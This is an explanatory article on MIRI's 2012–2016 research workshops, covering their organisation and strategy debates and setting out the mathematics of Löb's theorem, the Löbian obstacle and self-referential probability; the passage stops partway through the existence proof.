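# MIRI's research workshops of 2012 to 2016 and the results that came from them

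## Background: MIRI and the logic of self-reference

Between November 2012 and December 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held a series of small research workshops on the mathematics of machines that reason about themselves. Attendance was mostly by invitation. According to MIRI's own list, *Research Workshops*, most meetings had between eight and thirteen participants, and the longest ran for three weeks. Four results came out of the meetings or developed around them. One is a way to assign probabilities to statements that mention those same probabilities. Another is a family of programs that prove theorems about each other's code in order to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The third is a body of work on how an agent, a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal,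 could trust a successor that it builds. The latest is logical induction, a method for assigning and revising probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. All four draw on theorems about self-reference that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb proved between 1931 and 1955.

### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for its first four years it consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. MIRI's *2013 in Review* cites the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and the Sequences, a long series of online essays. MIRI moved away from outreach around the time of the first workshop. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the Center for Applied Rationality took over the institute's rationality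 training. On 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its new name, chosen to avoid confusion with Singularity University. The institute still did research, but at the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them.

The research concerned what MIRI called Friendly AI, an AI that improves itself repeatedly and keeps humane values while doing so. It was not obvious that such an AI could be studied mathematically before it existed, and *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) gives MIRI's reasons for thinking it could. It divides the open questions into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". How to extrapolate human values was a philosophy problem, because nobody could state it precisely. The example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty about self-modifying systems that the rest of this section builds up to. MIRI hoped to turn philosophy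 problems into math problems, and cited as precedents Claude Shannon's work on information, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's on rational choice, and Ray Solomonoff's on induction. These are real successes, but they don't show how often such attempts fail.

MIRI also had a practical reason to focus on precisely stated mathematical problems. A mathematician with the right background can work on them without sharing MIRI's worries about AI, whereas readers of work on strategy or philosophy must first accept many assumptions. As evidence, MIRI mentioned that Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of its first workshop result within hours of its posting.

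Yudkowsky explained the focus on proof in June 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a paper on the Löbian obstacle. An AI that can rewrite its own code might do so many times, and the risks accumulate. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of getting through a thousand rewrites safely is only about 37 per cent. He argued that statistical testing always leaves some chance of disaster at each step, whereas a proof leaves none if its axioms are true, and that computer chips are predictable enough for proofs about code to apply. He granted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it by comparison with chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is not enough to build a working chess computer, but a person who cannot describe even the infinite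 player is confused about the game. He admitted it was uncertain whether self-modifying AI resembles chess in this respect.

### Theories, proofs and numbers

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. If a proof in the theory T ends with the statement A, logicians say that T proves A and write T ⊢ A. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction.

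The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Seven of its axioms, including "x + 0 = x", describe addition, multiplication and the step from one number to the next. The remaining axioms express induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

The language of PA has terms for numbers, but not for proofs or programs. Gödel therefore gave every symbol a number, then encoded each sequence of symbols, and each sequence of formulas, as a single number. This is called Gödel numbering, and any reversible mechanical scheme will do. Since checking a proof is mechanical, there is a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the statement with code y. "A is provable in T" then becomes a claim about numbers, that Prf(x, y) holds for some x when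 y is the code of A. This claim is written **□A** and read "A is provable".

If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because one can exhibit the proof and check it. But if T does not prove A, it does not follow that T proves ¬□A ("A is not provable"), because there are infinitely many candidate proofs to exclude and no single exhibit would exclude them all.

Self-reference enters through the diagonal lemma. Write ⌜D⌝ for the code of the sentence D. For any formula A(x) about a number x, the lemma provides a sentence D such that

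T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

In other words, T proves that D holds exactly when D's own code has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the construction. Let B(x) be the formula "if we put the number x in place of the variable in the formula with code x, the code of the resulting sentence has property A", and let k be the code of B(x). Now let D be B(k). By definition, D holds exactly when the sentence we get by putting k into the formula with code k has a code with property A. That formula is B(x), so the sentence is B(k), which is D.

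The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking too literally the idea that D talks about itself, because the lemma shows that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they have the same meaning. The theorems below require only the equivalence.

### The liar sentence, truth and consistency

"This sentence is false" is the ancient liar sentence. If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. One can dismiss this as a defect of English, but the same reasoning in a formal theory leads to a theorem.

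Suppose that T had a formula Tr(x) that worked as a definition of truth. For every sentence A, T would then have to prove Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A: the code of "2 + 2 = 4" has the property Tr exactly when 2 + 2 = 4, and so on for all the rest. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not Tr(x)". The result is a liar sentence L with

T ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝).

By assumption, T also proves Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so it proves L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction. This proves Tarski's undefinability theorem, which states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language.

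Unlike truth, provability in T can be expressed by a formula of T. If "not provable" replaces "not true" in the liar sentence, the lemma gives Gödel's sentence G, with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. It follows that a consistent T does not prove G, and there is no paradox. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, by exhibiting the proof, and ¬□G, by the equivalence, and so would be inconsistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem comes from formalizing the last paragraph's argument in T. Let ⊥ stand for an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1, so that "T is consistent" is written ¬□⊥. The formalized argument is a proof in T that if T is consistent, then G holds. If T could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. Hence no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

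The theorem restricts only what a theory can prove about itself, so other people or other theories can still establish that T is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA.

As a corollary, a consistent T cannot prove that any statement A is unprovable in T. Everything follows from a contradiction, so T proves □⊥ → □A. A proof of ¬□A would therefore give a proof of ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove that.

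### Löb's theorem

Consistency is a weak requirement for a theory. Ideally, a theory is also sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. T cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence because, by Tarski's theorem, it cannot define its own truth predicate. It can express soundness only one sentence at a time, using the reflection principle □A → A, which means "if A is provable in T, then A". People who work with PA believe every instance of this principle for PA. Löb determined which instances T itself can prove.

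Löb came to the question through a puzzle that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own *un*provability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's 1955 paper answered this and contained a more general result, which Löb credited to the paper's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

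The proof needs only the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as the Löb conditions:

- (a) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- (b) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given proofs of "if A then B" and of A, one can join them into a proof of B.
- (c) T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is fact (a), proved inside T.

We now assume that T ⊢ □A → A. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the code of a provable sentence, then A" gives a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then A".

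1. T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → A), by the choice of S.
2. T ⊢ □(S → (□S → A)), by taking the left-to-right half of line 1 and applying (a).
3. T ⊢ □S → □(□S → A), by (b).
4. T ⊢ □S → (□□S → □A), by (b) again.
5. T ⊢ □S → □A, because (c) supplies the □□S that line 4 asks for.
6. T ⊢ □S → A, by line 5 and the assumption □A → A.
7. T ⊢ S, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. T ⊢ □S, by (a).
9. T ⊢ A, by lines 6 and 8.

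The assumption does its work only at line 6. Everything before that holds for any A at all, true or false.

The converse is trivial, because if T proves A, it also proves every conditional that ends in A, including "if A is provable, then A". So a theory proves its own reliability about A exactly when it proves A. Henkin's sentence is provable, since its equivalence to its own provability includes the direction that Löb's theorem needs. Gödel's second theorem also follows from Löb's theorem. When A is ⊥, □⊥ → ⊥ states that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

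T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□A → A) → □A. This formula is the characteristic axiom of provability logic, a system for calculating with □. Participants in the April 2013 workshop used this system to analyse programs that cooperate.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only on proof takes an action b only after it finds a proof of Good(b) in its theory T. Good(b) is the sentence that b achieves the agent's goal. One action available to this agent, the parent, is to build a second agent, the child, with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule for acting. If the parent rewrites its own code, the new version is the child.

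To build the child, the parent needs a proof that the child's actions will be good. It can get part of the way by inspecting the child's code, from which it can prove that if the child takes b, then the child has found a proof of Good(b). That gives □Good(b). What the parent needs is Good(b). To cross from one to the other it must have

□Good(b) → Good(b)

for every action b that the child might take. This is the reflection principle for T, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only for those b for which T proves Good(b) already.

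If the parent proved Good(b) for each of these actions in advance, it would have done all of the child's thinking, and there would be little point in having a child. The reason to build a successor, or to become one, is that it will meet situations and find proofs that the parent has not. The parent also cannot show that the child will never find a proof in favour of some disastrous action, because that would be a proof in T that a statement is unprovable in T, which the corollary above rules out.

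The result looks odd because the parent trusts its own conclusions. When it has a proof of Good(b), it acts. It never has to consider whether its proofs are reliable, because it uses them without reasoning about them. The difficulty arises only when it must reason *about* proofs it has not seen, even if they are of exactly the kind it routinely acts on.

Filling this gap with axioms stating that whatever the theory proves is true would make the theory inconsistent. Suppose that a theory includes □A → A for every sentence A, where □ refers to provability in the enlarged theory. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves every sentence, including contradictions.

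However, one can add trust in a different theory. Let PA₁ be PA plus axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, let PA₂ add the corresponding axioms about PA₁, and so on. A parent that uses PA₁ can approve a child that uses PA, because it can now infer Good(b) from "PA proves Good(b)". But the child, with only PA, cannot approve a copy of itself and must give its own successor a weaker fragment of arithmetic. If the first parent uses PA₁₀₀, the line can reach PA after a hundred generations.

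Two theories cannot avoid this problem by verifying each other. Suppose that T proves the reflection principle for a theory U, and U proves that T is consistent. T can check U's proof, so T proves "U proves that T is consistent". By the reflection principle for U, T then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent. A consistent theory can therefore prove the reflection principle only for weaker theories. As Yudkowsky described in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), this means that if AIs build their successors in the most obvious way, each successor has a weaker proof system than the AI that built it.

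The loss matters because a weaker theory justifies fewer actions. For example, PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, a true statement that certain sequences of numbers always reach 0, so an agent with only PA could not approve a plan that depended on the theorem. But self-improvement was supposed to make each version able to do at least as much as the one before.

Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff had worked on the obstacle in the summer of 2009, more than three years before MIRI's first workshop in November 2012. MIRI lists both men among that workshop's four participants.

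## How the workshops of 2012 to 2014 were organised

The November 2012 meeting was an experiment. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Mihály Bárász of Google worked together for a week and produced the core result of a paper on truth and probability. This success led MIRI to hold more workshops, as it explained in its review of 2013. MIRI had held an earlier workshop in March 2010, where five people discussed decision theory and about a dozen others joined some of the discussions. That workshop led to a mailing list where people, mostly from outside MIRI, developed the subject further.

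### The change of strategy

In mid-2012, before the workshops began, MIRI provisionally decided to cut back on outreach when Singularity University offered to acquire the Singularity Summit. It would have kept running the conference if the deal had failed. After the deal closed, its staff spent dozens of hours planning what to do next, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. They doubted that further outreach would add much, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was already doing more of it, a new centre at Cambridge was starting, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university.

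MIRI also considered strategic research into how AI is likely to develop and which interventions might help. It thought this work was valuable but hard to pay others to do. Few people had the necessary knowledge and analytic ability, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written down most of the existing analysis. Mathematical research seemed easier to delegate.

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it was now doing only research, which somewhat overstated the change. Yudkowsky stayed on salary while he wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long fan fiction about reasoning. At the end of the year MIRI found that the story was the most common first contact among people who later donated or did research. Networking events about AI risk itself seemed to have achieved almost nothing, so MIRI planned more of the indirect kind of outreach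 for 2014.

On 27 October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Yudkowsky defended the new strategy in a long conversation with three critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford; and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science who had attended the April workshop. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an edited transcript, and MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements after all five had approved it.

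Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not dealing with the problem, and he did not expect that to change. He argued that MIRI should use research workshops to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, and should find the money to pay them. He had little hope of handing safety results to some careless AI project thirty years later, because he thought a project had to build safety in from the start. He therefore wanted a community of people who would do the research, and cared less about people with influence over others.

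Muehlhauser's reasons were more varied. He agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but he also expected technical work to produce strategic insights that armchair philosophy would not. He thought it attracted more capable people than strategy research did, and hoped they would then think about strategy too. He was starting a reading group on a draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and some workshop participants were going to join it.

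Karnofsky asked whether MIRI meant to build its own AI or to produce knowledge for everyone, and whether it was attracting the right community for either purpose. Steinhardt doubted that AI researchers generally regarded self-reference as an important problem, and was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for making AI safe. He also thought that AI's complexity was a reason to rely more on statistical guarantees than on formal ones.

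Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee only for what it covered. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel have gone well, one can be confident about the next draw from that barrel. But an AI that has become far more intelligent by rewriting itself faces conditions that its tests never sampled. He wanted proofs about the reasoning inside the machine, particularly the part that approves changes to its own code, and not about the outside world, which he considered a poor fit for logic. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so an AI too fragile to cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky accepted that coping with everyday change and coping with self-improvement were basically similar problems, but he expected many more things to change at once during self-improvement. Neither man had evidence in 2013 that could settle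 the disagreement.

The dispute that mattered most for the workshops was over how far MIRI had to develop a problem before academics could take it on. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought that a description in plain English was enough, since academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky said that he treasured such people when they appeared but would not plan on finding them. He thought MIRI had to get a problem 50 or 80 per cent solved before it could pass it on. Karnofsky was more hopeful about academics. He said that they lacked a willingness to choose problems by their importance, but that MIRI would have many good researchers if it could get them to work on these problems anyway.

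MIRI's experience in 2013 gives Yudkowsky some support. Muehlhauser reported that the most common complaint from the leading researchers he approached was that MIRI's work was not formal enough or not clear enough to follow without a lot of effort. He also wrote that the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped. But researchers who understood a problem might also have left it alone because it seemed unimportant, which was closer to Steinhardt's worry.

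### Seven meetings in eighteen months

MIRI's official aims for the workshops were to find people to hire, to introduce more researchers to its research problems and to make progress on them. It was also short of money for salaries. Small meetings with varied formats and participants seemed a cheap way to learn how to produce this kind of research before hiring permanent staff.

The dates, participant numbers and topics below come mainly from MIRI's own list. "Logical omniscience" in the fifth row is the unrealistic assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

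| No. | Dates | Place | Length | Participants | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 8 days | 4 | The Löbian obstacle, approached through probability |
| 2 | 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12 | Several problems, including probabilistic reflection, cooperation between programs and the Löbian obstacle |
| 3 | 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 8 | The Löbian obstacle; probabilities for logical statements |
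| 4 | 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 11 | Decision theory |
| 5 | 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 7 days | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves; probabilistic logic; logical omniscience |
| 6 | 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 13 | The Löbian obstacle; combining logic with probability |
| 7 | 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 days | 9 | Decision theory; agents that trust their successors |

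The April 2013 workshop was deliberately broad. MIRI gathered as many people and tried as many problems as it could, to find out which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute. It had planned nine days with all twelve participants, followed by thirteen days with only the four from November. Instead, people came and went, and five stayed for the whole three weeks. Three lines of work made clear progress, and MIRI decided to hold further workshops that were shorter and more narrowly focused.

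In April, MIRI expected later workshops to have four to eight participants, but only the July workshop was that small. Muehlhauser judged that participants made less progress per day in July than in April.

That comparison is only an impression. MIRI had justified the workshops partly as a way to test hypotheses about research, but in December 2013 it admitted that it had made little progress on metrics or systematic experiments. Muehlhauser blamed the time executives had spent improving operations and his own failure to set deadlines. The workshops also differed in topic, size, length and membership all at once, so it would have been hard to tell which of these mattered even with good measurements.

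### Selection and costs

At first MIRI invited people to its workshops. In June 2013 it added an open application form, and by the end of the year it had received 227 serious applications, 47 of which it had not finished assessing. It considered 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI, so the form seems to have brought in roughly a dozen of the year's 35 workshop participants. For people who were not ready for a workshop, MIRI published a list of recommended courses. At least one reader, Nate Soares, worked through several of the textbooks and attended a workshop the same year.

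MIRI encouraged people to apply even if they could not attend the next meeting, and promised to tell applicants about later ones long before announcing them publicly. It also advertised the names of those who had already accepted. MIRI (2013) announced the December workshop in July, nearly five months ahead, and named Nate Ackerman of Harvard among the confirmed participants. By contrast, all nine participants in the seventh workshop had attended before, although MIRI's notice still invited applications for future meetings.

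In 2013, 35 people filled 55 workshop places, so attendance overlapped considerably from one workshop to the next. Only Yudkowsky attended all seven. Most of the others were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or independent researchers, nearly all under thirty. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people who would know the related results and how to write for peer review.

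MIRI's donors funded the workshops. MIRI's *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013) put further workshops at the top of the plans that donations would support. Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev provided $200,000 to match other donations, and the appeal reached its target. At later workshops in the Bay Area, MIRI paid all of the participants' expenses, including international flights. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the Oxford meeting.

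MIRI does not appear to have published the cost of any workshop. The only figure is an April 2013 forecast of about $5,000 for each of the later meetings that year. For four to eight participants, that is $625 to $1,250 a head, which leaves little for long flights, and most of the real meetings were larger. Even so, the direct costs were probably a small part of the budget. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), donors gave $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than in 2013. Four workshops at the forecast price would have taken less than two per cent of the 2014 total.

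The forecast probably left out staff time, which was scarcer. Muehlhauser, his deputy Louie Helm and the programme manager Malo Bourgon did the administration and organised the workshops. Muehlhauser handled the on-site logistics himself for some of the 2013 meetings to make sure everything went well, and later thought he should have let someone else do it, even if slightly worse. MIRI found it easier to host workshops after moving to a larger office, two and a half blocks from the Berkeley campus and half a block from a railway station.

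### How participants spent the week

Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on that week's problems. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Benya Fallenstein of Bristol University and a few others already knew the material, but about 35 people over the year, including visitors, did not. Seven of them came only for the first day, including the mathematician Nik Weaver, who had written a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on the Löbian obstacle and gave a tutorial on it at the December workshop.

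After that the participants worked on the problems together. In September they began by looking for well-posed questions in decision theory, and also invented new toy problems for testing theories. Work sometimes continued into the evening. When someone proposed going out to dinner during the July workshop, a researcher asked what they would talk about in a restaurant without whiteboards, and the group had food delivered.

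MIRI asked first-time participants to rate how happy they were to have come, from 0 to 10, and the median answer was 8.5. This suggests they enjoyed the week, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics.

### Writing up the results

MIRI published the workshops' results slowly. In March 2013, four months after the first workshop, it was still promising to write up what the four participants had found. A draft of the first paper was online by mid-April. Yudkowsky brought a draft on the Löbian obstacle to the April workshop, revised it heavily because of the progress there and published it in June. That paper took about two months of researchers' time. Other results took longer to appear, and MIRI's list, which continues to 2018, still describes the results from September 2013 as "being written up in various forms". MIRI also debated whether to release some results at all,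 including the probabilistic logic from the first workshop and one result from July, because publication is irreversible.

MIRI tried two ways of speeding things up. One was to separate research from exposition. Yudkowsky wrote rough notes on an open problem in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger, with several others, turned them into readable posts. The first appeared in December 2013.

The other was to write during the workshop itself. Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) that participants set aside time during the week and in the days just after it to write up their results while these "still feel fresh and exciting". They produced seven short notes, which Fallenstein introduced publicly the following week. Jeremy Hahn wrote one on scientific induction in mathematics, Yudkowsky wrote one on a puzzle called the procrastination paradox, and Soares and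 Nisan Stiennon wrote one each. Fallenstein wrote the other three.

MIRI pointed out that several of the notes built on the July and November workshops, and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done between meetings, so the December experiment partly served to clear a backlog of earlier work.

Writing quickly also made the notes less accurate. In the comments on *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, one reader argued that Hahn's note had calculated its updated probabilities inconsistently. Hahn apologised, said that a mistake was believable given how rushed the writing had been, and offered a modified example to show that the underlying worry remained. Another reader noticed that the argument in Yudkowsky's note depended on an unstated assumption, and Fallenstein agreed. Such errors seem acceptable in working notes, since readers could find them in a comment thread instead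 of waiting months for a paper. After the May 2014 workshop, MIRI again kept to short technical reports.

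## November 2012: probabilities that can refer to themselves

Under Tarski's theorem, a consistent theory cannot define its own truth. Christiano came to the first workshop with the idea that a theory could perhaps contain a symbol for its own probabilities instead, and that a fixed-point theorem might show that suitable probabilities exist. Yudkowsky recounts in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the four participants spent the week proving that successive versions were either impossible or useless to a self-modifying AI. Everybody was still in town the day after the workshop was due to end, so some of them kept working and found a version that looked workable. One commenter remembered that only Christiano and Herreshoff had the energy to come in that day, but Yudkowsky, who had stayed away, thought Bárász had come too.

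The idea came before the workshop, and the first version to survive came out of the meeting. Yudkowsky believed that without the AI problem to solve, the group would have produced only more impossibility results. That is hard to check, but the problem did shape the search, since the group rejected some versions for being useless to the AI in that problem.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (22 March 2013) announced the write-up, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, and described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The draft begins with two standard responses to the theorem, which are to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a separate, richer language, or to accept that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. The four authors found the second response unsatisfying because such a language has no way to test whether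 a sentence is undefined, and because many harmless self-referential statements become undefined too. Probabilities offered a way to keep more information about these sentences.

### Coherent probabilities

A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all of the theory's axioms hold. Every sentence is either true or false in a given model, but a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes can be true in one model and false in another. An assignment ℙ of numbers to sentences is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over models so that, for every sentence φ, ℙ(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

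*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the draft's equivalent definition, which does not mention models:

- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.
- ℙ(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology.
- ℙ(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

Any coherent assignment clearly meets these conditions. To prove the converse, we build a theory at random. We go through a list of all sentences, and whenever the theory so far does not settle the next one, we add either that sentence or its negation, each with the probability ℙ gives it conditional on the sentences already added. The finished theory is consistent and settles every sentence, so it has a model, and the probability that it contains φ is ℙ(φ).

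Readers of the walkthrough noticed that the three conditions, taken literally, did not seem to guarantee that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p". Requiring logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities fixes this small gap, and the third condition then follows from the other two.

Coherence rules out some simple ways of assigning probabilities. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested giving probability 1 to everything provable, 0 to everything refutable and 0.5 to the rest. Another reader replied with three statements about the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, which the basic axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Either choice is false, or choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false, or both are true. Exactly one of these must hold, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the proposal gives each one 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

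### The reflection principle

Let T be a theory that contains enough arithmetic for Gödel numbering, and let ℙ be a coherent assignment that gives every axiom of T probability 1. Let P be a new symbol, added to the language to stand for ℙ. ℙ is a function that mathematicians use from outside the language to assign numbers to sentences, while P is a symbol that occurs inside those sentences. Nothing yet forces the two to match, so a coherent ℙ could have ℙ(φ) = 1 and still give probability 0 to the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 1".

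The obvious way to tie them together is to require, for every sentence φ of the extended language and all fractions a and b, that

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No assignment of probabilities can satisfy this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If ℙ(G) is below 1, the requirement gives probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1", which is equivalent to G, so ℙ(G) = 1. If ℙ(G) = 1, then "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" also has probability 1, so the requirement read from right to left makes ℙ(G) less than 1. This is the liar paradox again, with "has probability below 1" in place of "is false".

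The workshop's solution was to keep only one direction.

**Reflection principle.** If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The first half of the argument about G still works, so ℙ(G) = 1, but the second half fails, so there is no contradiction. ℙ still mistakenly assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 1", although ℙ(G) is exactly 1. However, it also assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) > 0.999", and to the same sentence with any number of further nines, so the error is smaller than every positive fraction.

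Abram Demski, who had written a paper of his own on probabilities for logical sentences, worried about the one-way arrow. Many existing theories of truth also keep one half of Tarski's equivalence, and he asked whether one could satisfy the principle trivially by giving every statement about P probability 1. Christiano answered that coherence rules this out, because "P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.5" and "P(⌜φ⌝) > 0.5" cannot both have probability 1. He also pointed out that the principle implies a near-converse:

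if ℙ(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that ℙ(φ) were less than a. The principle would then give probability 1 to "P(⌜φ⌝) < a", leaving probability 0 that P(⌜φ⌝) lies between a and b. The same argument works if ℙ(φ) is greater than b. So the two directions differ only in whether the interval includes its endpoints. Christiano was happy to accept that limitation, since he never relied on exact comparisons between decimals when he wrote code.

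### A sentence with probability 30 per cent

Yudkowsky's example was the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which is equivalent to "P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3".

Suppose that ℙ(W) = 0.2. Since 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the sentence "0.1 < P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3" has probability 1. That sentence implies W, so ℙ(W) would have to be 1. Now suppose that ℙ(W) = 0.5. Then "0.3 < P(⌜W⌝) < 0.7" has probability 1. This implies that W is false, so ℙ(W) would have to be 0. The same reasoning excludes every value except 0.3.

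Assigning W a probability of 0.3 avoids the paradox. The principle then gives probability 1 to "0.2999 < P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3001", and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.3, but it doesn't determine which side of 0.3 the value falls on. Since W is equivalent to "P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3", that sentence also has probability 0.3, and "P(⌜W⌝) ≥ 0.3" has the remaining 0.7. Yudkowsky describes this as about a 30 per cent chance that the value is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit over.

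The example also shows why the intervals must exclude their endpoints. If the principle applied to 0.3 ≤ ℙ(W) ≤ 0.4, it would give probability 1 to "P(⌜W⌝) ≥ 0.3", which would make W false. Yudkowsky reported that the group had tried closed intervals "a fair bit" without success.

One reader worked out the precise meaning of "a tiny bit" here. Take a sentence Z equivalent to "P(⌜Z⌝) = 0". If ℙ(Z) were positive, it would exceed some fraction 1/n, so "P(⌜Z⌝) > 1/n" would have probability 1 and Z would have probability 0. Hence ℙ(Z) = 0, and "P(⌜Z⌝) ≠ 0" has probability 1. But P(⌜Z⌝) is also closer to 0 than 1/n is, for every ordinary whole number n. The models that carry the probability must therefore contain infinitesimals, numbers different from 0 but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Logicians call such models nonstandard.

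The same reader found a way to divide the probability of any sentence. Suppose that ℙ(H) = 0.8, and let K be equivalent to "H, and P(⌜H and K⌝) < 0.4". By the reasoning used for W, "H and K" must have probability exactly 0.4, which leaves 0.4 for "H and not K". Repeating this on each part indefinitely shows that no single model can have positive weight.

### Why such an assignment exists

These examples show what a reflective assignment would have to look like, but they don't prove that one exists. To prove that, the group used Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which concerns a map f that sends each point of a set to a collection of points in the same set. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, some point x belongs to its own collection f(x).

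Picture an assignment as a point with one coordinate for each sentence of the extended language, the coordinate being the sentence's probability. All such points form an infinite-dimensional cube. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give T probability 1. It has the properties that the theorem requires:

- A is not empty. Take one model of T and give probability 1 to whatever is true in it and 0 to everything else.
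- A is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. Averaging two assignments amounts to averaging the weights that they put on models.
- A is compact, so a sequence of points cannot wander off without accumulating somewhere in A. The cube is compact, and the conditions for coherence are equations that continue to hold in the limit.

Each assignment ℙ in A has a list of all the sentences "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" for which a < ℙ(φ) < b holds. This list describes ℙ to any finite precision. Let f(ℙ) be the collection of all assignments in A that give every sentence on the list probability 1. This collection usually has many members, so the group needed a theorem about functions whose values are collections instead of single points.

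The collection f(ℙ) is never empty. The axioms of T do not mention P, so one can take a model of T and interpret P in it as ℙ, which makes the whole list true. The collection is also convex, since the average of two assignments that give a sentence probability 1 also gives it probability 1.

The last condition is that f has a closed graph. This means that if the assignments ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … approach ℙ, the assignments ℚ₁, ℚ₂, … approach ℚ, and each ℚₙ belongs to f(ℙₙ), then ℚ belongs to f(ℙ). To check this, suppose that a < ℙ(φ) < b. Then ℙₙ(φ) also lies strictly between a and b for all large enough n. For those n, ℚₙ gives "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" probability 1, and so the limit ℚ does too. This step would fail with closed intervals, because ℙ(φ) could equal a while every ℙₙ(φ) was slightly below it.

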